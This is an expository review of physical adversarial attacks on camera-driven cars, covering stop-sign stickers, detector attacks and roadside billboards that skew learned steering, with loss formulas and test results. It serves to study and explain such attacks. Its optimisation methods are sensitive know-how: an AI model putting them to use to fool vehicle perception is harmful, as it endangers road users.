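# Physical adversarial attacks on camera-driven vehicles: crashes, traffic violations, lane departures and the contrast with route hijacking

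## How a camera-driven car works and what a physical attack must do

A physical adversarial attack on a camera-driven vehicle deliberately changes the scene ahead of the car, or the light that reaches its camera, so that the driving software produces a wrong output. The attacker does not alter the software or its stored images. Stickers on a stop sign, a stray line on the road or an image projected onto the asphalt can all do this. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that a printed image could still fool an image classifier after being photographed with a phone, and Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, date research on physical attacks from that result. Work on cars followed quickly. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 53 papers for *SoK*, their survey of the security of driving AI, and more than 86% of the work concerned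 perception, the part of the system that recognises what surrounds the car.

How an attack can affect its victim, the vehicle or model under attack, depends on how the victim processes each camera frame. Some cars pass the frame through a series of separate programs, while others feed it to one large neural network.

### A frame in a modular stack

A modular stack splits driving into parts that engineers build and test separately. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical layout, in which perception detects and classifies objects, prediction forecasts their movement over the next several seconds, planning generates a trajectory for the car, and control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Meanwhile, a localisation layer works out where the car is on its map.

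When a camera frame shows a stop sign, an object detector, usually a neural network, outputs a box around the sign with a label and a confidence score. A tracker then links detections across frames to give the planner a continuous record of the object, with its position and speed. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe the usual method in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. For each object, the tracker uses a Kalman filter, a standard statistical estimator, to predict where the object should appear in the next frame. It matches the prediction to an overlapping new box, then uses that box to correct its estimate.

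Detectors make mistakes even when there is no attack, so the tracker has rules for discarding brief ones. It opens a track only after the detector has found the object in a set number of consecutive frames, and it deletes a track only after a longer run of frames without a match. Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 0.2 times the frame rate for opening and twice the frame rate for deletion, which are 4 and 40 frames at 20 frames a second.

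Once the sign is being tracked, the planner schedules a stop at the line and the controller carries it out. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used a test system with a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which works from the gap between a desired and an actual value, handled speed, and a separate controller handled steering.

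By this stage, the system is no longer working from the camera image. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists as a disadvantage of modular stacks that they commonly reduce moving objects to three-dimensional boxes. This reduction also constrains an attacker, who must make a box vanish, appear, move or carry the wrong label, or shift a detected lane line, to affect any later stage.

The navigation command enters at the planning stage. Route-finding software turns the destination into a sequence of turns, and the planner picks a trajectory that follows them while avoiding the tracked objects, staying in the lane and obeying the traffic rules. The detector and the tracker do not need the route. If the route includes a left turn at a junction, a sticker that hides the stop sign there may therefore make the car go through without stopping, but the planner still has the instruction to turn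 left.

### The same frame in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model is a single learned model that turns camera images into steering commands or a planned path. Early versions learned to imitate human drivers from images alone, and they could follow a lane. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) explains why this was not enough to drive across a town. At junctions, some drivers in the training data turned left, some turned right and some went straight on, and the image a car sees as it nears a junction doesn't show which of these its passenger wants.

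Their remedy was to give the network a navigation command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", during training and again on the road. They compared two designs. One supplies the command as an extra input beside the image and the speed. Nothing forces the network to use it, and *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) describes networks of this design as often ignoring the command at test time. The other design uses the command as a switch:

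$$F(i, m, c) = A_c\big(J(i, m)\big)$$

Here *i* is the image, *m* is measurements such as the current speed, and *J* is the shared part of the network that condenses both into one internal description. Each command *c* has its own output branch *A<sub>c</sub>*, and *F* is the resulting steering and acceleration. The command "left" selects the left-turn branch whatever the image contains. But that branch gets its description of the road from *J*, so an altered image can change when and how sharply the car turns.

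Later systems receive the route in other forms. Wayve, a driving company, gave its model a route map as input, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023). Camera-based systems now typically receive GPS target points or short commands, according to Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Crash*. The model encodes this route information together with the image and the car's speed, and predicts waypoints, which are positions for the car to pass through. A conventional controller follows the waypoints. A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model that is built on a language model, takes in images and text, and outputs driving actions.

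All these designs except the switched one combine the image and the command inside the same network. An attacker has no explicit list of tracks to defeat, and a strong enough pattern in the image could in principle outweigh the command.

Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry systems were predominantly modular and that end-to-end designs were used only for demonstration. Nebot and Berrio Perez reported in 2026 that Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, had replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network, and that several other manufacturers planned comparable products. The driver still picks the destination in the navigation system. Attack research had focused on modular systems, and end-to-end driving accounted for at most 6.2% of the work in the survey by Shen and colleagues.

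### Adversarial examples, patches and tests

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write it as *x̃* = *x*₀ + Δ, where *x*₀ is the original image and Δ is the change, whose size they cap at a small limit ε. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign.

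The small limit suits digital attacks, which edit pixels after the camera has recorded them, but it suits physical attacks badly. Wei and colleagues point out that digital changes tend to be faint and to cover the whole image, and that a camera has trouble capturing them. Physical attackers therefore often concentrate the change in an adversarial patch, a bounded printed or displayed pattern that they optimise to mislead a model that sees it. The pattern can be as strong as they like inside its edges, but it is also visible. Chi, Msahli and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, class patches among the attacks that people detect easily.

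Studies also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows it fully, including its internal weights, and can calculate how each change to the pattern affects the output. A gray-box attacker knows part of it. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and usually designs the pattern on their own model, hoping it will also work on the target. Of the attacks Shen and colleagues reviewed, 66.7% were white-box, 24.1% gray-box and 9.3% black-box. Manufacturers keep their networks confidential, so a white-box result mostly shows that a weakness exists and is weaker evidence of who could exploit it.

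Component-level success means that the attacked model gives the wrong output, such as missing a stop sign. A system-level effect means that the whole vehicle does something wrong, such as driving past the sign. An attack's success at one level can differ greatly from its success at the other, as tests of complete driving systems from 2020 onwards have shown. To measure a system-level effect properly, researchers need a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what it sees next. They run these tests on real vehicles or in simulators, which can count infractions such as collisions, wrong-lane entries and red lights passed. In an open-loop test, they play recorded images through the model, and its outputs don't affect the next frame. The test therefore can't show whether a small steering error would grow on the road or the car would correct it a moment later.

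### Why one misread frame settles little

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it can recognise a sign from 50 metres away, it reaches the sign in 3.6 seconds, and a camera running at 20 frames a second records about 72 frames on the way. One misread frame changes almost nothing in a modular stack. With the settings that Jia and colleagues cite, the tracker drops an existing track only after 40 missed detections in a row, which takes two seconds, or nearly 28 metres at this speed.

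The car has to begin braking before it arrives, so the last few frames matter less than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues give a braking distance of around 15 metres at 30 mph (48 km/h). That leaves 35 metres, or about 50 frames, in which a detection would still give the car time to stop.

Suppose a sticker has a 50% chance of hiding the sign in each of those 50 frames. The tracker needs only four detections in a row to open a track, and the chance of such a run is more than 80%. If the sticker hid the sign in 90% of frames, that chance would fall below 1%. So an attack has less to do if it works from the first sighting than if it has to erase a sign that already has a track.

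In practice, however, a detector's misses cluster, above all by distance, rather than occurring independently. When Wang and colleagues filmed an unaltered stop sign, the older detector YOLOv2 found it in every frame between 4 and 10 metres, in 31.3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and in none beyond 20 metres. For such a detector, 50 metres is a generous assumption. An attack that works only at long range hides a sign the detector would have missed anyway.

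### Making a pattern work across many views

As the car approaches, the sign grows in the image, the viewing angle changes, and shadows or headlights may alter its colours. The lens and sensor add distortion and noise. Chi and colleagues also list colours that the printer cannot reproduce and stickers placed slightly out of position. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) observed that adversarial examples made by the standard methods often stop working after even minor transformations of this sort. An optimiser given only one image finds a pattern that suits that image, and the pattern may fail when the view changes.

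Their solution, expectation over transformation, puts the changing views into the optimisation itself. The attacker looks for the pattern with the lowest average loss over a whole range of viewing conditions:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, L\big(f(t(x')),\, y^{*}\big) \,\big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x′* is the altered object, for instance a sign with a patch on it.
- *T* is the range of viewing conditions that the attacker expects, with a probability for each.
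- *t* is one condition drawn from *T*, such as a view from 30 metres, slightly to the left, at dusk, with some sensor noise. *t*(*x′*) is the image the camera would deliver in that condition.
- *f* is the victim model and *y*\* the output the attacker wants from it.
- *L* is the loss, a number that shrinks as the model's output approaches *y*\*.
- 𝔼 is the average over all the conditions in *T*.

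Athalye and colleagues used a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target label, plus a penalty for visible difference from the original object. Averaging over every possible view is impossible, so at each step they sampled some views, averaged the loss over them and adjusted the pattern to reduce it. For three-dimensional objects, each sample had 40 views.

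They then 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. An image classifier labelled it a rifle, the target they had chosen at random, in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in only 2%. It labelled a baseball optimised to pass for an espresso as an espresso in 59% of photographs and as a baseball in 10%. The experiment used still photographs and a general-purpose classifier, with no car involved, but it showed that a single physical object could mislead a model from many directions.

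The method has drawbacks that recur in the driving experiments. *T* is the attacker's guess at the conditions on the road, and the result is not guaranteed in conditions outside it. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, so a more robust pattern tends to be more conspicuous. A low average can also hide a cluster of failures. A patch that works in most sampled views but fails between 15 and 25 metres would score well on the formula and still give the tracker the four detections in a row that it needs.

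### What the attacks aim at

Nearly all the experiments are designed to cause a failure within seconds of the car's camera picking up the attack. A collision can happen when the detector misses the vehicle in front or the tracker wrongly places it outside the car's path. A traffic violation happens when the car misses a stop sign or mistakes a red light for green. The car may also brake hard or stay stopped in the road needlessly because the software detects an obstacle that does not exist or a red light that never changes. A lane departure happens when a false lane line or a bad steering output takes the car out of its lane, possibly into other traffic.

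Route integrity is the car's ability to reach its intended destination by its intended sequence of turns. It can fail without a crash, traffic violation or lane departure, because a car can keep its lane, stop at every red light and still arrive at the wrong place. Route hijacking means deliberately causing this failure, which Sun and colleagues set out to do in their 2026 study.

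## Altered traffic signs and the dispute over moving cars, 2016–2018

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), tested whether an image altered to mislead a classifier would still mislead it after being printed and photographed. It needed only an office printer and a phone. Earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had assumed that the attacker could feed a file directly into the model.

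They attacked Inception v3, a general-purpose image classifier, with full knowledge of its weights. The simplest of their three methods, which they called "fast", changes an image *X* in one step:

$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

*J* measures the classifier's error on the correct label *y<sub>true</sub>*. Its gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error, and the method changes every pixel by the same amount ε in that direction. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and ε never exceeded 16 in the printing tests, so people would see faint noise or nothing. The other two methods took many smaller steps and produced finer patterns.

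Kurakin and colleagues printed the images and photographed the sheets by hand in normal indoor light. Software used codes in the corners of each sheet to crop the pictures and make them square again. With ε at 16, the classifier correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographed "fast" images and 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. They also measured a destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that stopped working after being printed and photographed. At the same ε, it was 12.5% for the "fast" images and 72.2% for the finest of the three patterns. In separate digital tests, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, while blur, noise and image compression could destroy 80–90% of the finer patterns.

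None of the methods accounted for the camera, so Kurakin and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve. But they had pointed the phone almost straight at the page. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), observed that the prints seemed to work only in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle, all of which change as a car approaches a sign.

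### The argument from a moving camera

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that an adversarial pattern depends on the scale at which the camera sees it. A camera has a fixed resolution, so the fine detail of a pattern appears only at some distances. An approaching car might briefly misread the sign, but it would read it correctly in most frames, and a simple majority vote over recent frames would give the right answer.

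To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the images to defeat YOLO, an object detector that processes a whole scene in one pass. They used the "fast" method, an iterative version of it and an older optimisation method called L-BFGS. They allowed much larger changes than Kurakin and colleagues had, with an ε of 51, to give the attacks a better chance. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. YOLO detected the following shares of the prints:

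| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| "Fast" method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS method | 34% | 33% |

The iterative pattern cut detections by more than half at 0.5 metres but made almost no difference at 1.5 metres. However, the detector already missed 72% of the unaltered prints at that distance, so an attack had few detections left to prevent.

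A smaller batch of 30 images showed the opposite trend. These patterns were coarser, and Lu and colleagues had computed them against a traffic sign classifier. YOLO detected 47% of the "fast" prints at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, where it still detected 30% of the clean ones. The researchers concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance, which need not be the closest.

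They also made larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, attached them to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen and the detector running in the car. The detector rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. The paper gives no frame counts for these drives, so they are only weak evidence for its argument.

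The attacks were also weak. None of the three methods accounted for changing views when computing the pattern. Lu and colleagues admitted that their way of attacking YOLO was not ideal, because it disturbed every number the detector produced, including box coordinates, when only the stop sign score mattered. They had shown that existing methods failed from a moving car but left open whether someone could design a pattern that worked from most viewpoints. If nobody could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

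### Robust Physical Perturbations

A method designed for changing views appeared the same month. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, called it Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for a change δ to the colours of a sign that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,\lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^{*}\big)$$

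The first term penalises large changes. The double bars denote the overall size of the change, and λ sets how heavily that size is weighted relative to the other two terms. A lower λ gives a stronger, more visible pattern.

*M<sub>x</sub>* is the mask, a grid with a one wherever the attacker may alter the image and a zero everywhere else. Multiplying δ by the mask erases changes outside the permitted areas. This keeps the pattern on the sign, since an attacker cannot alter the background. The mask can also restrict the pattern to a few sticker-sized patches. Eykholt and colleagues shaped some masks to resemble graffiti, which drivers often see and tend to ignore. The position of the mask affected the results, so they first computed a pattern over the whole sign to find the regions where the classifier was most sensitive.

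NPS stands for non-printability score, a term they borrowed from earlier work on glasses that fool face recognition:

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p \in R(\delta)} \;\prod_{p' \in P} \lvert \hat p - p' \rvert$$

*R*(δ) is the set of colours in the pattern, and *P* is the set of colours the printer can reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together the differences between that colour and every printable colour. If the colour is printable, one of those differences is zero, and so is the product. Only colours the printer cannot reproduce add to the score, so the optimiser avoids them.

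The last term averages the loss *J* over many views of the sign, as in expectation over transformation. *f<sub>θ</sub>* and *y*\* are again the model and the attacker's target label, and *T<sub>i</sub>* rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in view *x<sub>i</sub>*. Athalye and colleagues had generated all their views by computer, but Eykholt and colleagues suspected that simulated views would miss some physical effects, so they also photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light.

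### Laboratory and drive-by results for RP2

The researchers' main target was LISA-CNN, a network they trained to distinguish 17 common American road signs. It classified 91% of its test images correctly. They tried to make it mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

In the laboratory test, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. An image counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target label and had also read an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. A full-sized poster that looked like a faded stop sign succeeded from all 15 positions. So did a set of black and white stickers on a real sign. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering succeeded from 10 positions.

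The stickers' 100% success rate comes from 15 photographs of one sign, and in some of them the margin between the two signs was narrow. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the classifier gave the speed limit sign a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

For the drive-by test, the team mounted a phone on a car and recorded the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away as they drove towards it on a straight road at up to 20 mph. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame because they assumed a real car would also sample frames and combine the results by vote. LISA-CNN misread the poster as a speed limit in every sampled frame and did the same with the stickered sign in 84.8% of them. It classified an unaltered sign correctly throughout. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, misread a stickered stop sign as an 80 km/h limit from 12 of the 15 laboratory positions, and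 the corresponding drive-by attack succeeded in 87.5% of frames.

With rates this high, the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed would have produced the wrong answer. Their July objection therefore did not hold for these two classifiers, provided that the car could supply each one with a neatly cropped picture of the sign. In the experiment, a person cropped the pictures by hand.

### Cropped signs and whole scenes

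The Illinois group took up this point in October in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They distinguished between a classifier, which assigns a label to an image, and a detector, which must first find the objects in a scene. A car needs a detector because its camera records whole streets. The group ran two standard detectors, YOLO and the slower but more accurate Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's images and videos. Both found the stop sign in every altered image printed in the RP2 paper. In the videos, both detected the altered signs about as well as genuine ones.

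They gave several reasons why a hand-cropped sign was a poor substitute for a detector's view:

- Cropping a sign closely and resizing it to a standard square removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, so the test may not have shown that the pattern survives them.
- Detectors place their boxes imprecisely. The pattern therefore reaches the labelling stage shifted and rescaled by varying amounts, which could disrupt it.
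- The RP2 classifiers worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Each YOLO prediction drew on at least four times as many pixels, so an attacker would probably have to change more of them.
- A detector also uses the surroundings of the sign, which cropping removes.

Lu and colleagues also argued that if one pattern misleads a network from a continuous range of distances and angles, the network's errors must be organised by viewpoint. They saw no good reason why training would organise them that way. A simpler explanation seemed to be that cropping had removed the differences between viewpoints. The same doubt could apply to the 2016 experiment, in which software had warped every photograph back to a standard square.

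The test by Lu and colleagues was also limited, because the RP2 team had optimised its signs against two small classifiers and never against YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The October results showed that the patterns did not transfer to these detectors, but not what would happen if someone attacked a detector directly. Lu and colleagues said they were not claiming that detectors were immune, only that nobody had yet fooled one with a physical object.

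Eykholt and colleagues later tested the effect of cropping by repeating the sticker attack with partly random crops. LISA-CNN gave the target label in 70% of cases on average and any wrong label in 90%. For the second classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%. Precise cropping had helped the attack produce the target label, but it did not explain the whole effect. These tests did not measure the attack's effect on detectors.

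### Attacks built for detectors

Both groups reported attacks on detectors in December 2017. In a short preliminary report, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, the RP2 team (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) put two stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it. YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, which they thought would be too late for a car to brake. They reported no success rates.

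The critics reported more data on their own attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed approaches to stop signs and searched for a single pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's stop sign score across frames from 12 of the videos. The patterns worked well when inserted digitally into new videos, but only extreme ones worked when printed and attached to a real sign. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the mildest of three printed patterns in 121 of 185 frames (65%), slightly more often than an ordinary sign nearby (58%). It detected the sign with the most extreme pattern in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 74% for the ordinary sign. The ordinary sign was smaller, 20 inches across instead of 30, so these comparisons probably understate the patterns' effect.

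Faster R-CNN found a bright print of the extreme pattern in 1 of 35 frames in front of trees, but in 22 of 24 at close range against the sky. Lu and colleagues suspected that poor contrast with the trees had contributed to their best result. When they changed only a small part of the sign, as a sticker would, the attack succeeded only occasionally, even in digital tests. They concluded that physical attacks on detectors were possible but needed large changes, and that having to predict a box gave detectors some natural protection.

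The following April, a team from Georgia Tech and Intel produced much stronger results against the same type of detector, Faster R-CNN, in *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018). Faster R-CNN first proposes many overlapping regions that might contain an object, then labels each one. An attack that changes the label in one region fails if another region is still labeled a stop sign. ShapeShifter therefore averages the loss over all the proposed regions as well as over simulated views. It alters only the red part of the sign so that people can still read the white lettering.

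Chen and colleagues made one sign to pass for a person, one to pass for a sports ball, and one to pass for anything other than a stop sign. They set each up beside a real stop sign in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph from about 200 feet (61 metres), filming with a phone on the windscreen. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. Its detections of the altered signs were as follows:

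| Altered sign | Frames | Read as a stop sign | Read as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant as a person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Meant as a sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Meant as anything else | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This is the most convincing drive-by test of the period because a genuine sign stood beside each altered one. The detector could detect a stop sign at every distance filmed, so distance alone cannot explain why it missed the altered signs. No one had to crop the signs, and the pattern worked throughout the approach. The July prediction that a moving camera would defeat such patterns was wrong for this detector.

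But the attack required full knowledge of the model and conspicuous changes to the sign. In indoor photographs from 15 positions, the detector mistook the strong version of the "person" sign for a person in 87% and a subtler version in 13%. The signs also transferred poorly to other detectors. When Chen and colleagues tested the indoor photographs on detectors trained on the same image collection, most detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the third sign. The "person" and "sports ball" signs transferred better, but several detectors still recognised them as stop signs in nearly every photograph, so an attacker who didn't know which detector a car used could not have relied on any of the three.

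That summer the RP2 team published its full detector attack in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), with three changes to the method. First, the loss became the highest stop sign probability in any of the boxes that YOLO v2 predicts, five for each cell of a 19 by 19 grid. When that probability falls below the detection threshold, the detector misses the sign. Second, the team moved and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation, because early patterns had failed as soon as the sign shifted position in the image. Third, they replaced the penalty on the size of the change with one that favours smooth patterns, which remain effective from further away.

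They computed the patterns against YOLO v2 and then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to see whether the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign:

| Detector and attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2, two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, two stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

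Outdoors, the stickers lost much of their effect, and they failed in four out of five frames against the detector they were not designed for. Filming began 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign, well within the braking distance of a car at 30 mph, so the results apply more directly to a car already moving slowly.

In preliminary tests, Eykholt and colleagues also tried the reverse attack, with stickers designed to make YOLO v2 detect a stop sign where there was none. With the stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, it detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

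By the end of 2018, each side had been right about part of the dispute. Signs made to fool a classifier did not fool standard detectors, as the critics had found, and successful attacks on detectors did require obvious changes. But a pattern optimised for a moving camera and a detector's search for bounding boxes could still work. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) later extended the method to the newer YOLO v5 by also simulating blur and loss of resolution. They tested it at up to 30 metres, at angles of up to 60 degrees, and in sun, cloud and darkness. They also made a 2021 production car miss signs and misread them, without knowing how its sign recognition worked internally.

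### The presumed traffic violation

The papers of 2017 and 2018 present a missed stop sign as a danger on the road, but none of the models they tested controlled a car. A person drove in the drive-by tests, and in most of them the researchers analysed the video afterwards. Lu and colleagues ran YOLO live in the vehicle, but its output did not reach the brakes. These open-loop tests measured only whether an attack made the model miss or misread a sign, and the traffic violation was inferred from that result.

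The inference depends on parts of the car that the experiments left out. Eykholt and colleagues reasoned that a pattern that succeeded in both the laboratory and the drive-by test would probably work in conditions that cars commonly meet. They were more cautious a year later in the 2018 detector paper, where they called the effect on a full control pipeline an important open question and noted that a real system would generally act on a majority of its predictions. Chen and colleagues noted that a safety-critical system probably would not use a general-purpose detector like theirs, which was trained to recognise objects such as sports balls. Tests of sign attacks on production cars began in 2019, when *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial system.

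Researchers also disagreed about whether an attacker would bother altering a sign this way. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) observed that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, with far less effort and expertise. Unlike a bag, the RP2 stickers leave the sign readable to human drivers, who may see nothing worth reporting. A stronger objection in the paper is that a self-driving car has to cope with missing and misread stop signs even if nobody attacks it, because wind blows signs over, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and no detector is perfect. If the car can do that safely, hiding one more sign need not cause a crash. None of these experiments could test whether hiding a sign would cause one, because a person was at the wheel in every drive-by.

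## Billboards and painted lines against learned steering, 2018–2020

The sign attacks of 2016–2018 changed the label a network gave a sign, and another part of the car would have had to turn that label into a wrong movement. From 2017 onwards, several groups worked on networks that output the movement itself. Their usual target was DAVE-2, described by Nvidia in 2016, which takes an image from a front-facing camera and returns a steering angle. Udacity, an online education company, had published more than 100,000 road images, each with the human driver's steering angle, so researchers could train their own versions of DAVE-2 without collecting driving data.

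These networks followed the road ahead without navigation commands, so an attack could push the car out of its lane but had no route to change.

### From a wrong label to a wrong angle

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the altered image gets a different label from the original. A steering model returns a number, and Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, write the attacker's aim as the largest possible difference between two predictions:

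$$\max_{\tau}\; \lvert m(x+\tau) - m(x) \rvert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tau \rVert \le \epsilon$$

Here *m* is the model, *x* the original image, τ the change to it and ε the limit on the size of the change. Almost any change to an image shifts the predicted angle a little, so researchers count an attack as successful only if the error exceeds a threshold they choose. These thresholds vary widely. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate for errors above 3.5°, while the first billboard study used 19.8°.

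Some of the earliest evidence of large steering errors came from software testing. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran three versions of DAVE-2 on the same road images and searched for changes that made one network disagree with the others, so they did not need to decide the correct steering angle for every image. In the main driving test, the search could only change the brightness of the whole image. Starting from 2,000 images for each network, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements.

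In their best-known example, a network steers left round a bend but steers right when the same picture is slightly darker. There was no car, and the researchers inferred the guardrail crash described in the caption from the direction the network predicted for a still image.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, extended the approach to artificial rain, fog, blur and shifts in the camera's position. They assumed that a car should steer about the same way when only the weather or the light changes, and they reported thousands of violations of this assumption in three networks that had done well in a Udacity competition. Both projects edited stored images, usually across the whole frame. An attacker at the roadside cannot control the light or the weather, and needs an object that takes up only part of the camera's view.

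### One billboard for a whole drive-by

*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) puts its attack on a roadside billboard. Anyone can rent one, few rules govern what it shows, and drivers don't expect it to affect safety. A billboard stays in view for several seconds, so its pattern, like the one on an altered stop sign, has to keep working as the view changes.

Their solution was to optimise a single image over all the frames of a recorded drive-by:

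$$\max_{\Delta} \sum_{i} L\big(f(x_i + p_i(\Delta)),\, A_i\big)$$

Δ is the pattern on the billboard, and *p<sub>i</sub>* places it in frame *x<sub>i</sub>* at the size and angle at which the camera would see it. *f* is the steering network, *A<sub>i</sub>* is the reference steering angle for that frame, and *L* measures the difference between the two angles. The sum has the same role as the average in expectation over transformation, but the views come from real drives past a real billboard. A change that strengthens the attack at 25 metres may weaken it at 10. Zhou and colleagues therefore used each frame to change only the pixels that had the most influence in that frame. Where changes from different frames overlapped, they kept the one that gave the better total.

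Zhou and colleagues first inserted the patterns digitally into seven recorded scenes and tested four networks. The highest average error was 41.93°. The most resistant network, trained on images cropped to show only the road surface, had average errors from 0.44° to 25.01°. They attributed part of this resistance to the cropping, which made the network less likely to respond to anything beside the road.

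For the physical test, they put a printed billboard measuring 6 by 4 feet (1.8 by 1.2 metres) beside a straight campus road. A person drove past at 20 mph, filming from about 100 feet (30 metres) away, and a version of DAVE-2 processed the video afterwards. One design was meant to turn the steering left and another to turn it right. The table compares the average error that the optimisation predicted with the one measured from the printed billboard:

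| Weather and direction | Predicted error | Measured error | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.34° | 8.88° | 32% |
| Sunny, right | 20.09° | 15.49° | 19% |
| Dusk, left | 42.27° | 26.44° | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 26.54° | 8.45° | 0% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.66° | 4.86° | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.40° | 11.37° | 26% |

The average steering moved in the intended direction every time. It stayed almost straight with a plain white billboard, so the pattern caused the change. The printed billboards kept between 32% and 77% of the predicted effect, although Zhou and colleagues describe many of the measured errors as only slightly below the predictions. The error exceeded the threshold in 268 of 900 frames.

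They derived the threshold from the sideways distance *d* that a car would cover:

$$d = v \cdot t \cdot \sin(\alpha' - \alpha)$$

At a speed *v* of 20 mph, a car travels about 3 metres in a time *t* of a third of a second. If the wrong angle α′ differs from the correct angle α by 19.8°, the car ends up one metre off its line, according to the formula.

But this treats a steering error as an immediate change in the car's heading, which actually changes gradually as the driver turns the wheel. The Udacity data also record the angle of the steering wheel, which in ordinary cars is many times larger than the angle of the front wheels. If the tested network used the same scale, an error of 19.8° would move the car sideways by much less than a metre in a third of a second. The error in degrees is a measure of how strongly the billboard influenced the network, but a poor guide to how far a car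 would have strayed.

### An advertisement that still looks like one

The patterns in *DeepBillboard* bore no resemblance to ordinary advertising. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, tried to keep the original advertisement recognisable. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. One generates altered versions of the advertisement, and the other tries to tell them from the original. Their combined loss was:

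$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \lambda\,\beta\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\; l_f\big(f(X_{orig}),\, f(X_{adv})\big)\Big)$$

The first term keeps the altered advertisement close to the original. In the second term, *l<sub>f</sub>* measures the difference between the steering angles for the original video, *X<sub>orig</sub>*, and for the video with the altered advertisement, *X<sub>adv</sub>*. The exponential shrinks as this difference grows. λ sets the weight given to misleading the network relative to keeping the advertisement normal-looking, and β controls how sharply the exponential falls.

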